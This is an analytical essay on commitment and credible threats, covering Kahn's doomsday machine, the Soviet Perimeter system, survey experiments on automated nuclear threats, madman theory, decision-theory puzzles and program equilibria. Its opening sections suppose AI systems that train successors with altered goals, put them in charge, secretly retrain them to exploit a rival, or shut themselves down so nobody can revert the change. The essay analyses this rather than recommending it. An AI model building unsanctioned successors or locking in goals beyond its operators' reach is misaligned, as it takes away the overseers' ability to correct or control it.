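An AI system could delegate by training a successor with different goals and putting it in charge. This might suit a system that can't safely edit itself but can build another. The successor's goals need not be aggressive. It could have a surrogate goal, for instance, which would draw threats towards outcomes that wouldn't harm the system's principal.

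Suppose AI systems run the two firms to maximise profit. System A trains a successor that behaves as if each unit cost 25, gives it control of production, and lets system B examine it. If B has not delegated, B cuts output to 15, and A's firm earns 450. If the successor that B examines is the one that takes charge, B doesn't have to guess at hidden instructions, as B's manager had to in Katz's problem. A trial run of a copy would also remove much of the uncertainty about how a delegate will use its instructions.

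Readable code doesn't by itself prevent renegotiation, because B may learn exactly what the successor would do now without learning who can retrain it later. If A can still retrain the successor, it can wait until B has fixed its output at 15 and then retrain the successor to maximise profit, gaining the same 56 as the owner who secretly rewrote her manager's contract. This fails if B can keep reading the code until production starts and can still change its own output.

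A could also give up its access and shut itself down, which would leave no earlier system to change the instructions. The successor would have little reason to restore A's goals, since its own goals favour producing 30 units. That gives it an advantage over an agent that has only deleted its ability to back down and may later regret doing so. However, the company that operates the successor, or anyone else with access to its weights, could still retrain it.

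B can build an aggressive successor too. If both systems do so at the same time and each can read the other's successor, the firms earn 288 each. If the successors were unreadable, neither system would gain from making its own aggressive, and the firms would earn 400 each. Being able to verify commitments therefore makes both sides worse off here. Readable successors might avoid this loss by making their behaviour depend on each other's instructions. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes a widespread intuition that players who can see each other's strategies could achieve cooperation if each cooperated only with an opponent who uses the same strategy. If each successor produced 15 units on condition that the other did the same, the firms would earn 450 each, at the expense of buyers.

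Fixed goals also leave the successors free to delegate again. A successor that behaves as if a unit cost 28 has the same incentive as an owner whose costs really are 28, so it would gain by building a still more aggressive successor. If both successors do this, the new systems behave as if a unit cost 13.6, and each firm's profit falls from 288 to about 69. One more round pushes the price below the true cost of 40, and both firms lose money. If the original systems expect one further round, they choose milder goals for their first successors, but each firm still earns only about 220, less than the 288 it would earn if delegation stopped after one round. To keep profits at 288, each system would have to prevent its successor from delegating again, and its rival would have to be able to check that it had.

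## Automated nuclear retaliation as a threat delegated to a machine

The most extreme delegate strategists have imagined is a machine that retaliates against a nuclear attack without its owners' approval. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research organisation RAND, described one in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), part of which *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). In his example, the United States spends perhaps $10 billion on a device that can destroy all human life and buries it thousands of feet underground. A computer connects the device to hundreds of sensors around the country and sets it off if five nuclear bombs explode over the United States.

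Coding errors aside, Kahn thought the machine would seem an ideal way to deter a direct attack. A Soviet leader who ordered one would kill himself and his whole population, and the American government couldn't back down, because it would have no decision left to make. But Kahn also judged a deterrent by what happens when it fails, and by that standard he found the machine "totally unsatisfactory". A failure would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene, whereas he thought a deterrent had to be controllable. Even without the computer, he doubted that governments would pay billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world.

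Kahn saw a further problem with using the machine to deter lesser offences. If the United States published a list of forbidden acts and programmed the computer to destroy the world when the Soviets committed any of them, the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The first item on each list would probably be a ban on the other side's machine, so once both were running, each would trigger the other.

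Kahn worried that some colonel would ask for a doomsday machine, but found that everyone rejected the idea. He worried more about a milder version, in which an attack would automatically lead each country to destroy the other. Some people no longer found that bizarre, which he thought made it dangerous.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which reportedly entered service in January 1985. Its planners feared a decapitating strike, in which accurate American missiles fired from submarines near the coast would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped develop Perimeter, described how it worked:

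1. In a crisis, a senior official switched the system on. The rest of the time it lay semi-dormant.
2. The system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detected an explosion, it checked for a working communications link to the General Staff.
4. If a link worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. Someone who could order retaliation was presumably still alive.
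5. If the links were dead, the system transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

According to Engadget's book extract *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, this person might rank far below a senior commander. The officers could then launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

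Former Soviet officials have contradicted each other about how much of this was automatic, and even about whether the system existed. Several spoke in the early 1990s to BDM, a Pentagon contractor, whose study the National Security Archive released with *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). General Varfolomey Korobushin said Russia had a system that, once activated in a crisis, would launch all its missiles automatically. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser, said the system was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, also said they rejected the design, on Korobushin's advice.

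Some of these men may have been describing different designs. The journalist David Hoffman reports that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic system, decided it was crazy, and built one that left the decision to three duty officers. Reiter concludes in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), a chapter of his book on tied hands, that no state has given a computer the ability to start a war, even with Perimeter. A RAND analysis describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description would also fit a system with officers in a bunker, since they are not national leaders.

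Perimeter was therefore probably semi-automatic. The machine determined who could launch, and a person then decided whether to launch. This makes it a weaker commitment than Kahn's device, because an officer whose country had already been destroyed might see no point in destroying another.

### A deterrent that the enemy had not heard of

A secret system, like any commitment the other side hasn't seen, cannot deter an attack. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that on 13 November 1984 a Soviet missile took off from Kapustin Yar, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile rose from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites monitored the launch, but it seemed unexceptional and was soon forgotten. Even James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, seems to have been taken aback when the journalist Nicholas Thompson told him about Perimeter. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine'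 Still Ready for Action?* reports that he replied that he hoped to God the Soviets "were more sensible than that".

American presidents also delegated launch authority in secret. *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, an account of a book by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, calls the secrecy on both sides paradoxical because it weakens deterrence of the decapitating attack that delegation is supposed to prevent.

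The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter's main purpose was to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who receives a warning of incoming missiles may feel he must launch at once or lose the chance. Yarynich said that with Perimeter he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if he died. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and the system would shut down. On this account, Perimeter made accidental war less likely even if no enemy knew about it. It also wasn't a commitment in Schelling's sense, because it kept retaliation possible without taking away the leader's option to hold back.

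The commander of Russia's missile forces publicly confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was operational. In 2025, after former president Dmitry Medvedev referred to it online, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. The episode provides no evidence that reminders of the system make a rival back down.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is a way to threaten nuclear war without handing the decision to a machine or a delegate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers who are tied together. If one threatens to jump unless the other does as he asks, the other won't believe him. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and take them both down, because this only requires him to accept a greater risk of death.

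Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and the target would lose 2 by giving way. Nobody would believe a threat of certain war. But the threatener might be able to create a risk of war, say 3 per cent, that lasts until the target gives way. The target then expects to lose 3 by refusing but only 2 by giving way. The threatener runs the same risk, so its expected loss from carrying out the threat falls from 100 to 3, which it might accept for a prize worth 5.

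Reiter argues that states have never deliberately created a risk of accidental war to coerce a rival, and that fear of such a war has almost never made one side back down.

A launch system that might misfire also leaves something to chance, but it is less useful as a threat because it may misfire whatever the target does. The climber can step back from the edge once his partner agrees. If the 3 per cent risk continues after the target has given way, the target expects to lose 5 by complying and only 3 by refusing. As Schelling pointed out, a threat often needs a matching promise, in this case that the risk will end if the target complies.

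### The cost of a false trigger

Even a system meant only for defence can start the war it should prevent. Automating retaliation is worthwhile only if

(fall in the chance of attack × loss from an attack) > (chance of a false trigger × loss from a false trigger).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and that an attack would do the country 100 units of harm. The machine then prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm a year. If a false trigger would also do 100 units of harm, because the other side would retaliate, the machine is worthwhile only if the chance of a false trigger is below 0.5 per cent a year. At 0.2 per cent, the machine prevents a net 0.3 units of harm a year on average, and at 1 per cent it adds 0.5 units.

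This calculation assumes that an attack is equally bad with or without the machine. But automatic retaliation could turn a limited attack into a total war. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 80 without the machine and 100 with it. The expected loss from attacks then falls only from 0.8 to 0.5, and the chance of a false trigger has to be below 0.3 per cent.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors. A machine programmed to launch on such a warning would have started a nuclear war. Even one such false alarm in forty years is a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, five times the limit in the first example.

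Perimeter as Yarynich described it would not have responded to Petrov's alarm, because it was designed to detect explosions rather than approaching missiles and required a break in communications. Requiring two signs of attack can greatly reduce the risk of a false alarm. If each had a 1 per cent chance of appearing falsely during a crisis, and the two were independent, both would appear falsely in one crisis out of 10,000. But they may not be independent, because a conventional attack or a large earthquake could both shake the ground and cut communications. RAND treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. Adding conditions also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack.

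A human check helps only if the person is willing to overrule the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which could lead the next officer in Petrov's position to believe a false warning. They also describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983. A false trigger may be most likely during a crisis, which is also when leaders would switch on an automatic system.

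Some governments may accept these risks anyway. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect automation to appeal most to states that fear a first strike would destroy their ability to retaliate. In the calculation above, such a state believes the machine would greatly reduce the chance of attack. They also note that automated systems that follow fixed rules often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee, and they judged the machine-learning systems of the time too easy to fool to run nuclear operations without human control.

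### Testing automated threats on members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three preregistered survey experiments in the United Kingdom to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable when the aim is conquest rather than defence. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

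Participants first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear use. They then read an explicit version, in which Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at European targets, including in the UK, at the first sign that NATO had crossed this line. Either Putin would control the launch, or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both cases, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated case they also confirmed that the system was on.

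The first study had 800 members of the public, about 400 for each explicit threat. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and 54 per cent supported crossing it. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought nuclear use was probable and 45 per cent supported crossing. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic than when Putin controlled it. Crossing the line was strongly opposed by 20 per cent of those who read the automatic threat and 10.9 per cent of those who read the threat controlled by Putin.

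The first study told participants outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed these statements from the second study, which surveyed about 1,060 members of the public, because a real system might have an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The possibility of an override may have weakened the commitment, though chance could also explain the result.

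The third study surveyed 117 members of parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous warning | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

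MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the one that Putin controlled, and the small difference in their estimates of accident risk was not significant. Yet automation reduced support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, MPs may have been less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought it easier to justify backing down if they could point voters to an unprecedented machine.

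The answers about accidents complicate the case for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help a coercer by encouraging the target to back down. But in the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the risk of mistaken nuclear use by over 13 points if NATO stayed behind the line, and by only about 12 points if NATO crossed it. On these averages, automation did not increase the extra risk people saw in crossing. People may have become more cautious simply because the situation as a whole seemed more frightening.

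Explicit threats also provoked a backlash. In the first study, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, raised support for a significant increase in military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these effects, perhaps because opinions were already near the end of the scale. A coercer might still be tempted to make such threats, since they can work at once while the target's new weapons take years to arrive.

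These experiments measure the effect of a commitment that participants know is real, but a government would find it hard to give an enemy that certainty. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that a state would be very unlikely to share the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The state would also have reason to bluff, since it could gain the advantages of automation without the risks. They think even an uncertain claim might make a target hesitate, but they call the effects modest and note that many participants did not change their views.

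### An American Dead Hand, and pledges against one

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in *War on the Rocks*, a national-security magazine, that the United States might need its own Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders less time to respond to a first strike, so guaranteeing retaliation might require an automated system based on AI.

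Even writers who see benefits in military AI have opposed automating nuclear retaliation. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, for instance through better early warning, but that an accountable human should always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Others have stressed the danger of malfunction and hacking. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend making nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike, which would also deter an attack, but without a machine that might launch by mistake.

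China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have each made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Russia, the only country known to have built a Dead Hand, is not among them. Schwartz and Horowitz reported in August 2026 that Washington and Beijing had an informal agreement not to automate nuclear decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding agreement that includes more of the nine nuclear-armed states, although they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. Threats of automated retaliation face the same difficulty, because a state cannot easily prove whether its launch system is automated.

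A promise to keep a human in control may also rule out less than it seems to. Depending on the wording, it might allow Perimeter, since an officer in the bunker makes the final decision.

### From missiles to software agents

An AI agent could show a rival its code more easily than a government could reveal its launch system, but it would face some of the same risks. Readable code doesn't show that the agent will detect violations correctly, and the rival may learn from it how to avoid detection or fool the agent into acting. Kahn's rival lists also have a direct counterpart in two agents that each contain a rule to punish any opponent that has bound itself to punish others. Each would have grounds to attack the other as soon as they met.

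Nuclear planners have almost no data on how often a launch system would misfire, but operators of agents that handle small, frequent disputes can measure how often their agents make mistakes. Suppose an agent automatically cancels a contract when a payment fails to arrive, and wrongly cancels one contract in 1,000, losing 50 each time. The average loss is 0.05 per contract, so the threat of cancellation is worthwhile if it saves 0.2 per contract by discouraging late payment. After 10,000 contracts, the operator would have seen about ten wrongful cancellations and could check the estimate. This record would be less useful if thousands of copies of the agent shared a fault that appeared only in unusual conditions, since they could all cancel their contracts at once.

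Governments' reluctance to automate war is weak evidence about what operators of AI agents will do. Reiter's claim that states avoid binding themselves covers only commitments to fight, where a mistake does the most harm. A company that risks one bad contract has much less reason to keep a human in charge of every threat.

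## Becoming an agent that does not weigh the cost

A bargainer can also make a threat credible by not caring what it would lose. Kahn called this "the rationality of irrationality", because someone who weighs losses may have good reason to become, or at least resemble, someone who doesn't. In *On Escalation* (1965), he described a Chicken player who gets into the car visibly drunk, wears dark glasses so that it's obvious he can't see much, and throws out the steering wheel once the car is moving fast.

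Daniel Ellsberg, the strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on the idea in a series of public lectures in Boston in 1959. One of them, reprinted in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, set out the credibility problem. Another, on the political uses of madness, offered two solutions, which McManus (2019) recounts in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. A blackmailer can be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he can be perfectly predictable but have abnormal payoffs, for instance because he is indifferent to what he would lose in a war.

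Unpredictability, like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, works best when the victim has a lot to lose. If complying means losing 2, a 1 per cent chance of war should persuade a victim who would lose 1,000 in the war, but not one who would lose 100. A blackmailer who is certain to fight if refused would succeed against both.

Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant this as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. Richard Nixon saw it as an opportunity, although Ellsberg doubts that Nixon got the idea from him. According to Nixon's chief of staff, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected them to beg for peace within two days, but they did not.

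### Leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus argues that perceived madness can help or hurt a leader, depending on the kind. Some leaders calculate rationally but have extreme preferences, while others sometimes act without weighing the consequences. Either trait may be limited to certain situations or part of the leader's general character. She predicts the following effects on a leader's success in coercing others, and illustrates each with a case.

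| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **In certain situations** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59) |
| **In general** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi) |

General madness weakens a leader's threats because a threat must come with a promise not to attack if the rival complies. A leader who thinks he would lose little in any war will probably make another demand after this one, so his rival may prefer to fight before the leader gets stronger. A leader who attacks whenever his mood changes gives his rival little reason to comply, as does a launch system that might misfire whatever the target does.

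In September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain called Hitler "half mad", but he also told his cabinet after meeting him that he had seen no signs of insanity. Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler the Sudetenland would mean war. He also hoped that Hitler wanted only to unite ethnic Germans, as Hitler assured him, so conceding seemed to offer lasting peace. British officials later feared that Khrushchev would react emotionally, and they wanted to accommodate him. American officials were more willing to stand firm, partly because some of them, including Nixon, then vice president, suspected that his outbursts were an act. Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum in 1959.

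McManus presents these cases as a test of whether her theory is plausible, and acknowledges that other things affected each outcome. Her statistical work in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020) covers many more leaders, and uses news reports to measure how mad each was thought to be. She examined 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of leaders to see who started militarised disputes with whom, and 759 disputes to see whether the target responded with military action. The paper corrects a coding error in the original analysis, and the corrected results still give the madman theory little support.

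Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to become targets, and when they started a dispute, the other side was more likely to fight back. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders who started disputes while holding less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military strength. A weak state may find it easier to promise peace, because its rival has less to fear from it later.

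The finding about becoming a target held up in a long series of checks, though Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influenced it most. The finding about fighting back is weaker, because leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, and the effect disappears when reputation is averaged over five or ten years. News reports may also call a leader mad because other governments already have reasons to oppose him.

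Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) found somewhat more support for the theory. In five survey experiments, perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages against foreign adversaries but did them significant political harm at home, which may cancel those advantages. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* explains that voters value competence, and that foreign governments may doubt whether an unpopular leader can keep up a costly policy. In 2025, Donald Trump paused his tariffs for 90 days after American voters and businesses reacted badly, though he had not yet reached a single deal. The public at home can thus make a leader consider consequences that he claims not to care about.

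Most of this evidence is about appearing mad. An article in Lawfare argues that leaders find it hard to persuade anyone that they are mad, because they have to keep up the act consistently and observers form their opinions early. A bargainer who really didn't weigh the cost would avoid this difficulty, but a rational agent may not be able to become one simply by deciding to.

### Intending what you will have no reason to do

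In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered someone who can probably prevent a terrible attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation itself would only add to the harm. Kavka argued that it could be right to form this intention and wrong to act on it. But a rational and good person who knew this couldn't form the intention, and might have to deliberately corrupt himself to form it.

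Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presents a case without violence. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. But by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this at midnight. Kavka concluded that you can't intend to drink, however much you would gain from intending it, because intentions depend on reasons for the act.

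The puzzle forbids outside help such as hypnosis or a side bet. Kavka's argument is therefore strong against an agent that will reconsider in the afternoon with its judgement intact, but it doesn't rule out an agent changing how it will judge, which is the kind of self-corruption he had described in 1978.

David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. Suppose you would lose 10 if attacked and another 40 if you retaliated. Without a threat, the chance of attack is 80 per cent, so your expected loss is 8. If your rival knows that you would retaliate, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and your expected loss is 0.1 × 50, or 5. You do better to be someone who retaliates. For Gauthier, an attack is no reason to reconsider, since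 you accepted that risk when you chose the policy.

Derek Parfit replied that a disposition can be worth having even though it leads to irrational acts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man fears that the robber will kill the whole family even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly but thoroughly irrational. He then says that he loves his children and so asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has little reason to do anything but flee. The man was rational to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is still irrational.

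Another of Parfit's cases is a stronger objection to Gauthier. A man on a desert island has enslaved another by threatening to blow up the island, and he would carry out the threat. The slave makes himself visibly disposed to ignore threats, which is a good gamble because threatening him is now pointless. Then the slaveholder has a lapse and threatens him anyway. The slave knows that if he acts on his new disposition, both will die. Gauthier's principle implies that ignoring the threat is rational, which is hard to accept when giving in would save the slave's life.

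In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier partly retreated from this view, holding that an agent should follow through on a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Keeping a promise at a loss often passes too. Carrying out a failed threat does not. In the example above, retaliating leaves you with a loss of 50, while without the threat your expected loss was 8, and even an attack would have meant a loss of only 10.

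Parfit is probably right that the benefits of a disposition don't justify every act it produces. But the rival only needs to know whether the agent would retaliate, not whether retaliating would be rational. The dispute matters to the rival when the agent can still reconsider. If Parfit is right, a rational agent will then try to back down, so its threat is worthless unless something stops it. On Gauthier's 1984 view, a rational agent will carry out the threat even if nothing stops it from backing down.

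### Imitating a stubborn bargainer

A bargainer who is not stubborn may gain from the possibility that he is. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed how in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Suppose two players each demand 60 per cent of a pie, so a player who gives in gets 40 per cent. Each discounts future payoffs at 10 per cent a day. Each also has a 1 per cent chance of being a stubborn type, who will never accept less than he demanded.

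An ordinary player who waits a day instead of giving in loses about 0.04, a tenth of the 0.4 he could have had. If his rival gives in, he gains 0.2. He is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in when his rival gives in at a rate of 0.2 a day, and in equilibrium both players give in at that rate. The longer a player holds out, the more likely he seems to be stubborn, and after about 23 days only stubborn types would remain. A deal takes two and a half days on average, and each ordinary player's expected payoff is only 0.4, so delay wastes a fifth of the pie.

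A small difference in reputation can matter a great deal. Suppose player 2 has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, while player 1's chance is still 1 per cent. Player 1 now gives in immediately with 90 per cent probability. Player 2's expected payoff rises to 0.58 while player 1's remains 0.4, even though both players are probably ordinary.

Demanding a larger share makes it harder to build a reputation for stubbornness. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn but player 1 demands 80 per cent, player 2 loses little by waiting, because giving in would get him only 20 per cent. Player 1 again gives in immediately nine times out of ten. Abreu and Gul also found that when many kinds of stubborn player are possible but all are very rare, the delay almost disappears and the more patient player gets the larger share.

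### When the rival can read the agent

Imitation works in this model because neither player can see what type of player the other is. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *The Commitment Races problem* that bluffing is impossible when others can observe your thoughts. A program that would eventually give in can't pose as stubborn to a rival that understands its code, just as nobody in Kavka's puzzle can fool the scanner.

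A program that can modify itself doesn't have to pretend to be stubborn, because it can make itself stubborn. If its rival reads the modified code in time, the rival concedes at once and there is no delay. If neither program reads the other's code in time, a clash is far more likely than in Abreu and Gul's model. Two human players who each have a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn will both be stubborn in one case out of 10,000. If each program has a 50 per cent chance of having already made itself stubborn, both will be stubborn in one case out of four, and they will never reach a deal.

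McManus's distinction between situational and general madness suggests that an agent would do better to make itself indifferent to losses in one dispute than to all losses. Indifference to all losses would give others a reason to disable the agent before it made its next demand. Chamberlain had to take Hitler's word that his ambitions were limited, but an agent's readable code could show where its extreme preferences end. The rival would still need assurance that the agent won't give itself a new extreme preference after winning the dispute.

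### Updateless decision theory

An agent could also follow Gauthier's original principle all the time, instead of making a separate edit for each dispute. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong, is one way to do this. Most decision theories tell an agent to update its beliefs on what it has observed and then choose the best act. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and judges it by the beliefs it had before observing anything. In symbols, it picks the policy π that maximises

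Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where P(w) is the prior probability of a possible world w, and U(w, π) is the agent's payoff in that world if π is its policy. Because others may predict or read the policy, U includes the effects of their reactions to it. The agent then does what the policy prescribes, even if it now knows that another act would be better. It would drink Kavka's toxin, because agents with that policy get the million dollars.

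Suppose a target would lose 2 by complying with a threat and 10 if the threat were carried out. An agent that updates will comply when a threat arrives. An updateless agent compares policies in advance. Assume that 90 per cent of possible threateners read the target's policy and make no threat if the policy is to refuse, while the other 10 per cent threaten anyway and follow through. With a policy of complying, the agent loses 2, because everyone threatens it. With a policy of refusing, its expected loss is 0.1 × 10, or 1, so it refuses. If a threat arrives, the agent knows it has met one of the 10 per cent, but it still refuses and loses 10, like the man on Parfit's island. If the policy deterred fewer than 80 per cent of threateners, complying would be better. The agent might also refuse only with some set probability.

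The same reasoning can support making threats. Suppose a threatener would gain 2 if the target complied and lose 5 by carrying out its threat. Threatening every target and following through on refusals is worthwhile if more than five in seven comply. An updateless agent that expects four in five to comply would adopt this policy, with an expected gain of 0.6 per threat. If it then meets the agent that always refuses, it loses 5 and the target loses 10, even though each followed the policy that looked best in advance.

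Much therefore depends on the beliefs an agent starts with and how long it thinks before settling on a policy. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and argues that agents have strong incentives to do it early, before others have fixed their own policies. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

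The threatener could avoid the clash by threatening only targets whose policy is to comply. The target could likewise comply only with threateners who would threaten it regardless of its policy. But each policy then depends on the other, and updateless decision theory doesn't specify which agent should adapt to the other.

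## How programs can act on each other's source code

Two updateless agents can clash because the best policy for each depends on the other's. Game theorists study this dependence with a *program game*, in which each player of an ordinary game such as Chicken submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and chooses its player's action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by replacing only its own program.

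Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, mainly with software that trades over the internet in mind. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet published a closely related theory in 2010, in which players choose *commitment devices* that respond to each other. These devices could represent legal contracts or firms' pricing policies. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that Tennenholtz's programs can randomise as they run, while the devices in the later theory follow fixed rules, though players may randomise when they choose a device.

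A program game assumes that nobody can alter a program after submitting it, and that the code each side reads is the code that runs. It therefore leaves out the backups and hidden successors that make self-modification hard to trust. Even under these assumptions, readable code doesn't always prevent conflict. Two players in Chicken still crash if each submits a program that goes straight whatever code it reads.

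Readable code also does not remove the equilibria of the original game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any equilibrium in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. But readable code can add better equilibria, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

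| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In the ordinary game, both therefore defect and each get 1, although both would prefer 3.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest remedy is a program, often called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with itself:

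```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to my code:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this type can also support a wide range of outcomes in other games, because they can punish any opponent that isn't a copy.

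CliqueBot is very fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, the program's logic doesn't change, but the two versions no longer match, so both defect. Two companies that each wrote their own CliqueBot would almost certainly get a payoff of 1 each.

### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program looks at what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it:

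```
DUPOC(opponent):
    search all proofs of at most k characters
        for one that opponent(DUPOC) = cooperate
    if there is one:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so its owner never gets 0. With a large enough k, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is hard to predict because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about it. That looks like an endless regress, which no proof of limited length could contain. Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and after a few minutes' discussion around 95 per cent guessed that the proof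 search would fail and the programs would defect.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. A consistent system can therefore prove "if this has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the claim sounds as if it should apply to any statement.

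If the statement "Both copies of DUPOC cooperate" had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can verify this from the code, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof.

The theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate."

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof that both programs will cooperate.
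2. A proof that both will cooperate causes both to cooperate.
3. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of Ψ.
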